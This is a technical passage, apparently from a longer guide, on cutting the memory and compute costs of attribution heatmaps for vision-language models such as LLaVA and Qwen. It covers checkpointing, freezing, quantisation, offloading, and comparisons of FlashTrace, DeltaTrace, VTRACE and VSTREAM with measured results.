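| 4-bit weights | 29 to about 20 GB | Longer | No |
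| Smaller image | Depends on the model | Shorter | No |
| Move stored activations to CPU memory | 29 to about 15 GB | Up to twice as long | Yes |
| Split the model across two GPUs | 29 to 15 GB per GPU | Little change | Yes |

A researcher who has to explain the original run exactly should use CPU memory or a second GPU rather than quantisation or smaller images.

### Freezing the parameters and switching off the cache

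Freezing means setting `requires_grad` to `False` for every weight. This removes the parameter gradients and the layer inputs stored to compute them, but does not change the logit or the gradients at the image tokens.

The memory saved by freezing the weights depends on the length of the input. With trainable weights, a run at 4,096 positions peaks at 34 GB at the start of the backward pass. Parameter gradients then accumulate as the stored activations are freed, leaving 28 GB of weights and gradients at the end. At 640 positions the activations are small, so memory peaks at the end of the pass, and freezing the weights lowers that peak from 28 GB to about 17 GB. PyTorch keeps parameter gradients until the code clears them. If they aren't cleared, a second run at 4,096 positions would start from 28 GB and reach 48 GB.

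Bhatia and Dangel (2024), in *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation*, tested which layers drop their inputs when frozen. Fully connected layers, which contain nearly all of a transformer's weights, drop them, but convolutions and batch normalisation in evaluation mode keep theirs. This hardly matters for LLaVA, because a vision transformer such as CLIP has only one convolution, which cuts the image into patches, but it matters more for convolutional encoders. In ResNet-101, a convolutional image classifier, the forward pass peaked at 7.83 GiB whether all the weights were trainable or only the input needed gradients. Bhatia and Dangel's replacement layers lowered the peak to 5.24 GiB when only the input needed gradients.

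Freezing also saves time. Bhatia and Dangel found that it cut a forward and backward pass from 1.39 to 1.13 seconds (19%) on LLaMA3-8B and from 2.09 to 1.55 seconds (26%) on Mistral-7B. Based on the operation count, the saving should be one third (4Ps instead of 6Ps), but a real run also includes other work that freezing doesn't remove.

An attribution run generates no further tokens, so it doesn't need the key-value cache. Switching the cache off saves up to 2.1 GB for LLaVA at 4,096 positions, or less if the cache shares memory with the keys and values that the backward pass needs.

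Reusing the key-value cache from the original generation skips most of the forward pass but breaks the attribution. The cached keys and values have no gradient record, so the backward pass can't get from the answer token to the image tokens.

### Gradient checkpointing

Gradient checkpointing stores activations at only a few points of the forward pass. When the backward pass reaches a stretch between two of these points, the code runs that stretch forward again to recover the missing activations. The technique comes from the older literature on automatic differentiation. Chen, Xu and colleagues applied it to deep networks in general in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016) and reduced the memory used by a 1,000-layer image classifier from 48 to 7 GB.

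In a transformer, the natural points to store are the boundaries between layers. For LLaVA's decoder at 4,096 positions, these take

4,096 positions × 4,096 entries × 2 bytes × 32 layers = 1.07 GB.

The backward pass also needs the internal activations of the current layer, which take 0.47 GB. With 14.1 GB of weights, the total is 15.7 GB.

Chen and colleagues recommend storing about √n layer boundaries for n layers, which is the source of the O(√N) memory figure for LXT. For LLaVA, that would be six boundaries, each followed by five or six layers. But the rule assumes that a boundary takes about as much memory as a layer's internal activations. In LLaVA's decoder, the activations take 14 times as much, so recomputing six layers at once would need about 3 GB, compared with 1.5 GB when every boundary is stored. The Transformers library normally checkpoints every layer, which is close to the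 best choice here.

Recomputing activations requires an extra forward pass. In training, this adds about a third to the number of operations. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on world models for physical AI, gives the same figure. Korthikanti and colleagues measured 39% more time on one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model. The relative increase is larger for attribution, because the backward pass through frozen weights takes only about half as many operations as in training. At 4,096 positions, the run grows from 137 to 201 trillion operations, or 47%. At 100 trillion operations per second, that takes 2.0 seconds instead of 1.4.

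Spare memory can eliminate some of this recomputation time. *Cosmos 3* ranks operations by how much computation each stored byte saves, then keeps the results of the highest-ranked ones until the memory budget runs out. Attention outputs save the most computation per byte. Keeping them for LLaVA at 4,096 positions would take 1.1 GB and save up to 9 trillion of the 64 trillion recomputed operations.

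Korthikanti and colleagues instead recompute only the attention scores, softmax and weighted sum, which take a lot of memory but few operations. This added 7% to the time for the same layer. FlashAttention already rebuilds the attention weights in its backward pass, so this method is mainly useful with eager attention.

For a method that needs gradients only at the input, checkpointing lowers peak memory with eager attention from 131 GB to about 23 GB, because only one layer's attention maps are in memory at a time. The saving is smaller for gradient-weighted attention in its usual form, because it keeps the maps and gradients of every layer, which alone take 69 GB. To get a similar saving, that method would have to combine checkpointing with accumulation from the top layer down.

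*Low-Memory Neural Network Training* (2019) notes that checkpointing has no effect on a model's accuracy. The gradients are also the same as without it, provided that the second forward pass repeats the first exactly. Two things can prevent this in an attribution run:

- **Dropout.** LXT's example switches the model to training mode, because the Transformers library doesn't allow checkpointing in evaluation mode. Training mode also turns on dropout. LXT's patch sets the dropout rate to 0, but a researcher working without the patch has to do this by hand.
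- **Temporary changes to the model.** The second forward pass runs during the call to `backward()`. If the code modifies the attention function or adds a rule for relevance propagation and then removes it after the first forward pass, the recomputation uses the unmodified model.

### Stopping the backward pass early

If the heatmap needs only one score per image token, the backward pass can stop at the image embeddings and the vision encoder can run without gradient recording. This saves less than half a gigabyte for LLaVA-1.5 with a fused kernel, but more for models whose encoder processes thousands of patches.

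The backward pass can also stop inside the decoder, for example at layer 17 of 32. The researcher detaches the hidden states that enter this layer and turns on their gradients. PyTorch then records only the upper 16 layers, which cuts the stored activations from 15 to 7.5 GB and halves the computation in the backward pass.

Recording the whole forward pass and then requesting gradients only at layer 17 shortens the backward pass but does not reduce peak memory, because PyTorch has already stored the lower layers' activations.

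Stopping the backward pass early doesn't change the logit, but the scores then omit any mixing between positions that happens below layer 17. This is acceptable for Grad-CAM but riskier for input×gradient and relevance propagation, whose scores are supposed to describe the input.

### Quantised weights and smaller images

With checkpointing, the weights account for 14.1 of the 15.7 GB. Storing them as 4-bit numbers reduces them to 3.5 GB, or 4–5 GB with the scaling factors and the parts that usually stay in 16 bits. A checkpointed run at 4,096 positions would then need about 6 GB.

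The backward pass works with quantised weights because they are frozen and need no gradients of their own. The software converts each weight matrix back to 16 bits, multiplies by it and discards the copy. These conversions add time to every pass, including the recomputation. Kempner Institute's *ML Efficiency* describes QLoRA, a fine-tuning method that also sends gradients through a quantised, frozen base model. LXT's developers advise accumulating relevance in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, to avoid numerical errors.

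Quantisation rounds the weights, so the attribution explains a slightly different model. This does not matter if the 4-bit model also wrote the answer. Otherwise, the researcher should check that the quantised model gives the answer token a similar logit, and compare 4-bit and 16-bit heatmaps on a few inputs short enough for both runs to fit in memory.

Shrinking the image helps only if the model uses fewer image tokens as a result. LLaVA-1.5 uses a fixed number of image tokens, so a smaller image saves no memory. In Qwen2.5-VL, each token covers 28×28 pixels, so limiting the longer side to 448 pixels reduces a 640×480 photograph from 391 tokens to 192. The model's answer may change, so the researcher needs to regenerate it from the smaller image before explaining it.

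### Offloading and splitting the model

Offloading moves stored activations to CPU memory during the forward pass and brings them back when the backward pass needs them. In PyTorch, `torch.autograd.graph.save_on_cpu()` does this without changes to the model. For LLaVA at 4,096 positions, 15 GB must be copied in each direction. At 25 GB per second, a realistic rate for a current connection, the transfers take 1.2 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for the attribution. Checkpointing saves almost as much memory and adds about 0.6 seconds.

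Chen and colleagues point out that the two methods also work together. With checkpointing, only the 1.07 GB of layer boundaries has to move, which takes less than 0.1 seconds. This is mostly useful for very long inputs, since the boundaries take 4.3 GB at 16,384 positions. Offloading the weights is harder because the software has to load each layer again for the backward pass, and tools written for text generation may not do so.

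The simplest way to use two GPUs is to put half of the layers on each. Each GPU then holds about 15 GB in the example without checkpointing. The GPUs work one at a time, so the run is no faster, but only one hidden state per position has to move between them in each direction.

Korthikanti and colleagues found that dividing a model's layers among GPUs doesn't reduce activation memory on the first GPU during training. To keep all the GPUs busy, the first one has to start several inputs before the gradients of the earliest return. Attribution usually processes one input at a time, so dividing the layers also divides the activations. Even the 131 GB run with eager attention would therefore fit on two 80 GB cards, taking about 66 GB on each.

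The alternative, tensor parallelism, divides every layer among the GPUs. The GPUs all work at once, but they have to exchange results several times per layer, which requires a fast connection. Dividing the layers also changes the order of some sums, so rounding can change the logit slightly.

### Measured savings on Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports the memory use of two gradient methods with and without memory-saving measures. LLaVA-CAM computes a class activation map in the style of Grad-CAM. IGOS++ optimises a mask over the image through repeated forward and backward passes.

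Gu and colleagues compared them with their own two forward-only methods, TRACE and CoPAIR. TRACE divides the image into 64 regions and looks for the 10 that best support a given answer. It draws 32 random sets of 10 regions, shows the model each set alone and records the answer's probability. It then makes the regions in the seven best sets more likely to be drawn in the next round. After five rounds, or about 164 forward passes, TRACE returns the best set it has tested. CoPAIR merges the regions into larger groups and tests the groups individually and in pairs.

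The test used RePOPE, a corrected version of a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present in an image. A mask "repairs" a wrong answer if the model answers correctly when given only the selected regions. Memory and time are averages over 100 samples. The repair rates cover 270 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 300 from LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

| Model | Method | Original memory (GB) | Reduced memory (GB) | Time (s) | Answers repaired |
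|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-CAM | 27.1 | 16.0 | 11.3 | 69.6% |
| | IGOS++ | 35.2 | 18.4 | 22.0 | 72.6% |
| | CoPAIR | 7.2 | – | 12.7 | 84.4% |
| | TRACE | 7.2 | – | 15.8 | 94.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | LLaVA-CAM | 37.1 | 16.3 | 15.4 | 68.3% |
| | IGOS++ | 93.9 | 18.9 | 22.5 | 70.3% |
| | CoPAIR | 13.4 | – | 17.0 | 82.7% |
| | TRACE | 13.4 | – | 22.3 | 96.0% |

On LLaVA, the measures cut memory by 56% for LLaVA-CAM and 80% for IGOS++. Both methods then fit on a consumer card with 32 GB, the RTX 5090. They needed only 2.9 and 5.5 GB more than TRACE, most of whose 13.4 GB is the model's weights. (The figures are probably in binary gigabytes, since the weights alone take 14.1 decimal GB.)

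These savings can't be attributed to any single measure, because Gu and colleagues changed several settings at once and measured the original figures on an RTX PRO 6000 but the reduced ones on the RTX 5090. For LLaVA, the changes included frozen parameters, gradient checkpointing, no key-value cache, 16-bit numbers, FlashAttention-2 where available and a limit on image size. The changes listed for Qwen don't include freezing or checkpointing.

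As a rough estimate from the formulas, LLaVA's parameter gradients take about 13 GiB, so freezing the parameters could explain more than half of LLaVA-CAM's 21 GB saving, but not most of the 75 GB that IGOS++ saved. IGOS++ may originally have processed several masked images in one batch, since the settings for the comparison include a batch size of one. The limit on image size probably did little, because LLaVA uses 576 tokens for an image of any size.

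The study reports no times for the original settings, so it's unclear how much the memory savings slowed the methods down. The reported times also seem to cover more than the attribution. TRACE took about 0.14 seconds per forward pass on LLaVA. At that rate, LLaVA-CAM could run 113 passes in its 15.4 seconds, but its own calculation should need only a few. Most of the time probably went to testing masks of increasing size, because Gu and colleagues counted a repair for LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ if any mask along their ranking corrected the answer.

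That rule favours the gradient methods, because TRACE had to succeed with one final mask. But TRACE had already tried about 160 masks in search of a high probability for the target answer, which is nearly what the repair test measures. Its high repair rate shows that the search works, but is weaker evidence of why the model originally gave the wrong answer.

Gu and colleagues also report insertion scores. To compute these, they add regions to a blank image in order of importance and average the answer's probability along the way. TRACE's set of 10 regions has no order, so for this test they used it as the start of a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the region that raises the probability most.

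| Insertion score | Qwen, POPE | Qwen, RePOPE | LLaVA, POPE | LLaVA, RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.765 | 0.375 | 0.756 | 0.370 |
| IGOS++ | 0.775 | 0.372 | 0.788 | 0.359 |
| Greedy search | 0.931 | 0.806 | 0.915 | 0.768 |
| TRACE + greedy search | 0.935 | 0.805 | 0.917 | 0.786 |

On POPE, the original benchmark, the task was to explain the model's decision. The search methods did much better on both, but the insertion score is an average of the probability they directly maximise. They also needed about 4,000 forward passes per answer, which would take around nine minutes at TRACE's speed on LLaVA, not the 22 seconds in the first table.

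The study is good evidence that gradient methods can fit on a 32 GB card for single images. It is weaker evidence that forward-only methods are more faithful in general, because it proposes TRACE and its comparison on these two models omits relevance propagation and input×gradient. IGOS++ needed more memory and time than LLaVA-CAM and repaired only 2–3 percentage points more answers.

### When a run fails

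Several failures come from how PyTorch implements checkpointing. Its older, re-entrant version runs the first forward pass without gradient recording and starts a separate backward pass for each recomputed stretch. Attention maps returned by that first pass therefore have no gradients. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.checkpoint*, this version also raises an error when code requests gradients only at selected arrays, as a researcher might when stopping at a chosen layer. The newer version, `use_reentrant=False`, supports such requests, according to PyTorch's documentation.

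Freezing layers with `detach()` or `torch.no_grad()` causes another common error. PyTorch's *Improve checkpoint docs to warn users about detached gradient issues* warns that checkpointing fails in models that do this. Setting `requires_grad` to `False` on the weights avoids the problem, because gradients can still pass through the layer.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "element 0 of tensors does not require grad" | The image tokens have no gradients, or `no_grad()` or `detach()` cut the path to them | Freeze only the weights and turn on gradients for the image tokens |
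| "None of the inputs have requires_grad=True" | Re-entrant checkpointing received an input without gradients | Turn on gradients before the first checkpointed layer |
| Checkpointing "is not compatible with .grad()" | The code requests gradients at selected arrays under re-entrant checkpointing | Set `use_reentrant=False` |
| Checkpointing is on but the peak doesn't fall | The model is in evaluation mode | Switch to training mode with dropout at 0 |
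| The logit changes between identical runs | Dropout is active | Set every dropout rate to 0 |
| The heatmap changes when checkpointing is on | The code removed a patch before the backward pass | Keep the patch until `backward()` has finished |
| The image tokens have no gradient, but the logit is correct | The run reused the cache from generation | Process the whole sequence again with the cache off |
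| The first run fits and the second doesn't | Parameter gradients or old outputs are still in memory | Freeze the weights, move the scores to the CPU and delete the outputs |
| Memory runs out although enough seems to be free | The free memory is in small pieces | Set `PYTORCH_CUDA_ALLOC_CONF=expandable_segments:True`, as Gu and colleagues did |
| Memory still runs out with checkpointing | The method keeps every attention map | Accumulate relevance from the top layer down, or use a method that doesn't read the maps |

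## Attributing a whole answer instead of one token

The memory and compute estimates so far are for one answer token. A vision-language model often writes several hundred tokens, and models that reason before answering can write thousands. Making a separate map for each of T tokens takes T backward passes. If one map for the whole answer is enough, the researcher can add up the tokens' log-probabilities and run a single backward pass from the sum.

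### Re-running a finished answer

Cached generation leaves no gradient record, so attributing a whole answer requires a second run of the model, just as attributing a single token does. The researcher feeds in the image and the question, followed by the complete answer. Supplying the answer's tokens instead of letting the model choose them is called teacher forcing. The last position of the prompt gives the logits for the first answer token, the first answer token's position gives those for the second, and so on. One forward pass therefore recovers the logits for the whole answer.

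This pass takes little time compared with generation. To generate each token, the GPU has to read all of LLaVA-1.5-7B's weights from main memory, which takes at least 7 milliseconds at 2 TB per second, or 2.1 seconds for 300 tokens. The re-run processes all positions at once, and the operation formula gives a time of about 0.13 seconds at 100 trillion operations per second.

The re-run should use the saved token IDs, because converting the answer to text and back can split words differently. If the model always picked the most likely token, the token with the highest logit at each position should match the next token of the answer, except in rare near-ties. Mismatches at most positions usually mean the code is reading the logits one position too early or too late.

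### A 300-token answer under each scheme

If LLaVA-1.5-7B receives the usual 640 positions of image and question and writes 300 tokens, the full sequence has 940 positions. A forward pass over it takes 13.1 trillion operations, and a backward pass with frozen weights takes 13.6 trillion.

| Scheme | Passes | Trillion operations | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over the answer | 1 forward, 1 backward | 27 | 0.3 s | 1 map |
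| Sum over each of 10 sentences | 1 forward, 10 backward | 149 | 1.5 s | 10 maps |
| Each token separately | 1 forward, 300 backward | 4,100 | 41 s | 300 maps |
| Integrated gradients on the sum, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 1,340 | 13 s | 1 map |
| Integrated gradients for each token | 50 forward, 15,000 backward | 205,000 | 34 min | 300 maps |
| Masking 64 image regions in turn | 65 forward | 850 | 9 s | 300 coarse maps |
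| Masking 576 image tokens in turn | 577 forward | 7,600 | 76 s | 300 maps |

Running 300 backward passes after one forward pass requires `retain_graph=True` in the `backward()` calls, which keeps the stored activations in memory until the last pass. At this length, the activations take only about 3.5 GB with a fused kernel. Gradient checkpointing would save most of that memory, but recomputing the activations for every backward pass would raise the time from 41 to 80 seconds.

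The time needed to compute separate maps grows faster than the length of the answer, because a longer answer needs more backward passes and each one covers a longer sequence. For a 3,000-token answer, the summed map would take 1.2 seconds and separate maps would take 31 minutes, which is 46 times as long as they would take for 300 tokens.

Forward-only methods become more competitive when the researcher wants a map for every answer token, because one masked forward pass with the answer fixed shows how the log-probability of every token changes. For a single answer token, masking all 576 image tokens one at a time took about 285 times as much computation as one forward and backward pass. For 300 maps, it takes less than twice as much as the gradient method, and masking 64 larger regions instead takes about a fifth as much as the gradient method.

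### What a summed map hides

For input×gradient and AttnLRP, one backward pass on the summed score gives exactly the sum of the separate maps, up to rounding. AttnLRP's modified derivatives depend only on the forward pass, so they are the same for every answer token. But the sum no longer shows which region supported which word, and positive and negative scores can cancel. Here is an example with invented numbers:

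| | "red" | "bus" | "parked" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus region | 2.0 | 1.5 | −3.0 | 0.5 |
| Road region | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The summed map ranks the road above the bus, although the bus region had the larger effect on every word. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* applies integrated gradients to text and, for each segment of a reasoning trace, measures both the overall size of the attribution and the consistency of its direction.

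Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and sets negative products to zero. A summed run does this only after adding the gradients for all the answer tokens, so gradients of opposite sign cancel first. If an attention weight has a gradient of 2 for one token and −3 for another, separate runs keep the first and drop the second. The summed run has a gradient of −1 and drops both, so its map isn't the sum of the separate maps.

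The choice between logits and log-probabilities also affects the result. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "bus" 0.99, these derivatives are 0.4 and 0.01. A gradient map of the summed log-probability therefore mostly reflects the words the model was least sure of. Summing logits instead gives every token the same starting weight.

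Holding the answer fixed can also hide the image's indirect influence through earlier answer tokens. Once the answer contains "red", a second "red" two sentences later may depend mainly on the first, so the image gets little credit for it. Walker and Ewetz (2025) argue in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that relating generated tokens directly to the prompt leaves out this influence between generated tokens. Their method, CAGE, builds a graph of how each generated piece depends on the prompt and on earlier pieces, then follows the paths back to the prompt. They report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% on text.

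Summing scores by sentence or reasoning step is a useful compromise. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues pool attention–gradient scores into maps that show how much each reasoning step draws on earlier ones. In the models they studied, deep layers gradually lost this connection to earlier steps. A single map for the whole answer would not show this loss.

### FlashTrace: treating a span as one target

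Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, developed FlashTrace for text-only reasoning models. It uses no backward pass. Instead, it measures how much of a position's hidden state y comes from a contribution z:

max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If y is (3, 1) and z is (2, −1), removing z leaves (1, 2). The size falls from 4 to 3, so the contribution scores 1.

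Through attention, source token j contributes αᵢⱼvⱼ to position i, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and vⱼ is the source's transformed value vector. Attributing 300 answer tokens separately would mean comparing 300 contributions per source, each with its own token's hidden state. FlashTrace instead sums the hidden states of all 300 tokens and compares the total with the source's total contribution, vⱼ Σᵢ αᵢⱼ. It can add the attention weights first because vⱼ is the same for every answer token. The compute-heavy vector calculation then happens once per source instead of 300 times.

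FlashTrace's second step handles reasoning text. In a pilot test on one example, the original input's share of the attribution fell from 19% to 7% when the model reasoned before answering, because the reasoning tokens received most of the rest. FlashTrace therefore runs again with the reasoning tokens as its target, weighted by their scores from the first run. If the reasoning tokens received 80% of the attribution in the first run, FlashTrace multiplies the input scores from the second run by 0.8 and adds them to those from the first.

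FlashTrace needs the attention maps from every layer, but it can rebuild them one layer at a time. On Qwen3-4B with 2,048 tokens, this cut peak memory from 35.4 to 13.4 GiB and raised the time from 2.0 to 2.8 seconds.

The largest reported speedup is for long outputs. On a machine with five 80 GB A800 GPUs, FlashTrace attributed a 5,000-token output in under 20 seconds. Information Flow Routes (IFR), an earlier method that uses the same comparison of vectors but one output token at a time, took over 38 minutes. The order can change when the outputs are short. On questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages, AttnLRP was faster than both:

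| Context length | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | IFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 1.2 s | 3.6 s | 5.1 s |
| 4,096 tokens | 2.6 s | 9.1 s | 12.7 s |

Pan and colleagues also ran AttnLRP once for each output token and averaged the maps. If they didn't rescale the maps before averaging, a single backward pass on the summed logits would have given the same average, so AttnLRP could have been even faster.

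The evidence for the recursive step is weaker than the evidence for the speedup. In the deletion test, the researcher masks input tokens from the highest score down and averages the response's remaining probability, so lower values are better. Recursion hardly changed FlashTrace's score on MoreHopQA, another dataset of multi-step questions. It scored 0.127 without recursion, 0.128 with one extra run and 0.133 with three, although Pan and colleagues write that the first extra run significantly improves faithfulness. A stricter score that also accounts for the size of the attributions improved only from 0.209 to 0.205.

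FlashTrace works less well when many tokens each contribute a little, which could matter for images because an object usually covers many patches. It can also give formatting tokens too much credit.

### DeltaTrace: comparing two runs

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also tested only on text, explains the summed log-probability of a fixed response. It runs the model twice with the same response, once on the original prompt and once with the tokens under study replaced by an end-of-sequence token. It then divides the difference between the two log-probabilities among the replaced tokens, so their scores add up to that difference.

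An ordinary derivative describes a very small change, but replacing tokens is a large one. DeltaTrace therefore uses the slope between the two runs. Suppose a layer multiplies a and b, which are 1 and 2 in the masked run and 3 and 4 in the original. The product rises from 2 to 12. DeltaTrace multiplies each factor's change by the average of the other factor:

- a receives 2 × 3 = 6
- b receives 2 × 2 = 4

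These add up to the actual change of 10. Ordinary derivatives at the original values would give 8 and 6, or 14 in total.

One reverse pass carries these slopes from the response back to the input. In attention layers, DeltaTrace rebuilds the attention weights of both runs block by block, as FlashAttention does for one run. It goes through the blocks twice, first to collect an average for each row and then to pass the slopes back. It also recomputes other activations one layer at a time. Its extra memory therefore grows linearly with sequence length, although the number of attention operations still grows quadratically.

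For the 300-token LLaVA example, two forward passes, recomputation for both runs and the reverse pass would take about 66 trillion operations, or 0.7 seconds. That is about 2.5 times as much computation as one ordinary forward and backward pass on the summed score, and it still produces a single map.

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, using one recursive step, on 16 examples with Qwen3-8B:

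| | DeltaTrace | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Total time for 16 examples | 11.40 s | 12.16 s |
| Peak memory | 18.76 GB | 21.49 GB |

Each reported time is the sum of the examples' median times, so DeltaTrace took about 0.7 seconds per example. The model's weights account for about 16 GB of each memory peak. The advantage in this test is small, but it could grow with length if FlashTrace stores its attention maps. Some runs ran out of memory in a separate test of increasing response lengths on one MetaX C550 GPU.

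DeltaTrace also works on Qwen3.5-9B, where some layers use a recurrent memory instead of ordinary attention. These layers have no softmax attention map, so gradient-weighted attention can't handle them in its usual form.

### VTRACE: one matrix for every token

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VTRACE, a method designed for vision-language models. VTRACE runs the model once over the image, the question and the fixed response, and builds a matrix W of direct contributions between all pairs of tokens. It first subtracts the average image contribution from each image token's contribution, and the average text contribution from each question token's, to leave what is specific to that token. It then measures how far each earlier token's contribution points in the direction of the update that an attention layer adds to a position's hidden state, sets negative values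 to zero and averages over the layers.

The matrix also gives the indirect contributions. After scaling W so that its largest entry is about 1, VTRACE adds up all paths from one token to another:

R = W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I.

The series ends because each token can contribute only to later ones. Suppose an image token contributes 0.1 directly to "officer" and 0.5 to the earlier word "cap", which contributes 0.6 to "officer". The image token's total contribution to "officer" is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, an image patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct contribution, 51st by strongest path, and 2nd when VTRACE counted every path.

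To explain a different answer token, VTRACE reads a different column of R. It then multiplies each earlier token's contribution to the target by one plus the total contribution that token received from other tokens. Explaining all generated tokens instead of one span raised the median time from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds. For 3,000 tokens, R has 9 million entries and takes up 36 MB at 32-bit precision, far less than the attention maps of all heads and layers.

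VTRACE normally runs three more forward passes, with the image, the question or both masked, to adjust the balance between image scores and text scores. The adjustment multiplies every image score by the same factor, so a researcher who wants only an image heatmap can skip these passes.

At about 3,000 tokens, VTRACE used 31 GB and AttnLRP used 87 GB. All the attribution tests ran on one RTX PRO 6000 with 96 GB. AttnLRP probably ran with eager attention, because the memory formula gives a similar figure, 80 GB, for a decoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B's shape with eager attention and a 32-bit softmax. The default model in these tests, Qwen3-VL-8B, is slightly larger than LLaVA-1.5-7B. With a fused kernel, the formula gives 25 GB for the LLaVA-shaped decoder, so AttnLRP might then need no more memory than VTRACE.

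Yuan and colleagues also state that AttnLRP needs one backward pass per target token. This is true for a separate map of each token, where VTRACE has an advantage, but not for a single map of the whole response.

### Attribution while the model is still writing

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, use a trained estimator instead of a backward pass. Their method, VSTREAM, shows which image regions a vision-language model is using while it is still reasoning. It works as follows:

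1. A separate vision model, DINOv3, groups the image tokens into regions, typically 16 to 128, that roughly follow objects.
2. For each finished span of text, VSTREAM averages the attention from the span to each region, separately for every head in every layer. A model with 1,152 heads in total gives 1,152 numbers per region.
3. A linear estimator multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up. The result predicts how much the span's log-probability would fall if the model couldn't see the region.

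Training used 2,000 examples and took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. For each example, Kang and colleagues blocked attention to 32 random combinations of regions and measured the actual effect on the fixed response. This required 64,000 masked runs, so the method makes sense only for a model that the researcher will use many times.

During generation, VSTREAM reads attention weights, which a fused kernel doesn't return. VSTREAM needs only the rows for generated tokens, so a researcher could process the image and question with a fused kernel, then switch to standard attention for generation. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each new token would then add 1.2 MB of attention weights over the 576 image tokens, or 0.35 GB for 300 tokens. Averaging the weights over regions as each token is generated would reduce this further. Usman and colleagues' measurements suggest that standard attention also adds little time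 during cached generation.

The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, averaged over five types of task. The prediction score measures how well a method predicts the effect of masking regions, and the drop measures the effect of removing the five highest-scoring regions. Higher is better for both. The times for 300 tokens are the measured times for 10 tokens multiplied by 30.

| | Time for 300 tokens | Prediction score | Drop |
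|---|---|---|---|
| VSTREAM | 0.7 s | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| AttnLRP | 78 s | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| TAM, which uses intermediate activations | 57 s | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Plain gradient at the image pixels | 84 s | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Average attention | 0.6 s | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Random scores | 0.3 s | 0.31 | 0.10 |

AttnLRP took 78 seconds, about twice the 41 seconds estimated for LLaVA, which is reasonable for a larger model running on a real GPU. Results for the three other models, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, MiMo-VL-7B-RL and Cosmos-Reason1-7B, were similar where they could be compared.

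VSTREAM is about as faithful as AttnLRP in this test and far faster when the user wants attributions throughout a response. But its estimator was trained on the same kind of masking that the test uses, which gives it an advantage. The estimator was also trained only on responses with correct final answers, so its scores could be less reliable when the model has made a mistake, which is when a user is most likely to want them.

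### Faithfulness of the new methods

The teams that developed FlashTrace, DeltaTrace, VTRACE and VSTREAM also ran these comparisons, and none of them tested all four methods together. AttnLRP is the one method that appears in every comparison, and its results vary widely. In Liang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, it did poorly on deletion but often found the right evidence:

| Text only | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
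|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score, mathematics problems (lower is better) | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| Deletion score, MoreHopQA (lower is better) | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| Deletion score, HotpotQA (lower is better) | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Evidence found, variable tracking | 79% | 77% | 88% |
| All supporting facts found, HotpotQA | 88% | 75% | 85% |

In variable tracking, the model must follow a chain of assignments such as X₂ = X₁ through a long text. The HotpotQA comparison has only 48 questions, and AttnLRP leads DeltaTrace by one question.

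AttnLRP's deletion scores match those reported by Pan and colleagues to three decimal places, so they are probably the same results, not an independent confirmation. Its evidence-test results differ much more. On one variable-tracking task, AttnLRP found 21% of the evidence in Pan and colleagues' test and 83% in Liang and colleagues', while FlashTrace found 70% and 72%. Both tests selected the top 10% of tokens, but the later one ranked only tokens in the passage. AttnLRP may have given many of its highest scores to other parts of the prompt.

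The deletion test also suits DeltaTrace especially well because it replaces tokens with the end-of-sequence token, as DeltaTrace does when computing its scores.

For heatmaps, Yuan and colleagues' results on Qwen3-VL-8B are more relevant. They blurred or restored image regions in order of their scores and measured the likelihood of the full response. These are averages over six visual reasoning benchmarks:

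| Image tokens only | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.382 |
| Attention rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 |

FlashTrace's large lead over AttnLRP on text disappears in the image comparisons, so text results don't reliably predict which method gives the better heatmap. DeltaTrace has no published image results in these comparisons. VTRACE did best on all six benchmarks, mainly because it follows indirect paths. When a separate ablation removed those paths, its insertion score fell from 0.631 to 0.578, slightly below AttnLRP's average.

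## Which methods are run on large assistants, and how to choose one

Recent attribution studies of vision-language models mostly use models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One exception, a study of counting, applied gradient-weighted attention to a model with 32 billion.

### Gradient-weighted attention on a 32B model

Sengupta and colleagues investigated why vision-language models miscount objects. They drew synthetic 512×512-pixel images with up to 50 separate shapes and varied one property at a time, such as the objects' colour or the background's texture. They made the question more specific in steps, from a plain request to count the objects to one that named their colour, pattern and shape. They computed heatmaps for four models, the largest being Qwen2.5-VL-32B, using gradient-weighted attention and Grad-CAM, and measured how much the heatmaps overlapped with the objects.

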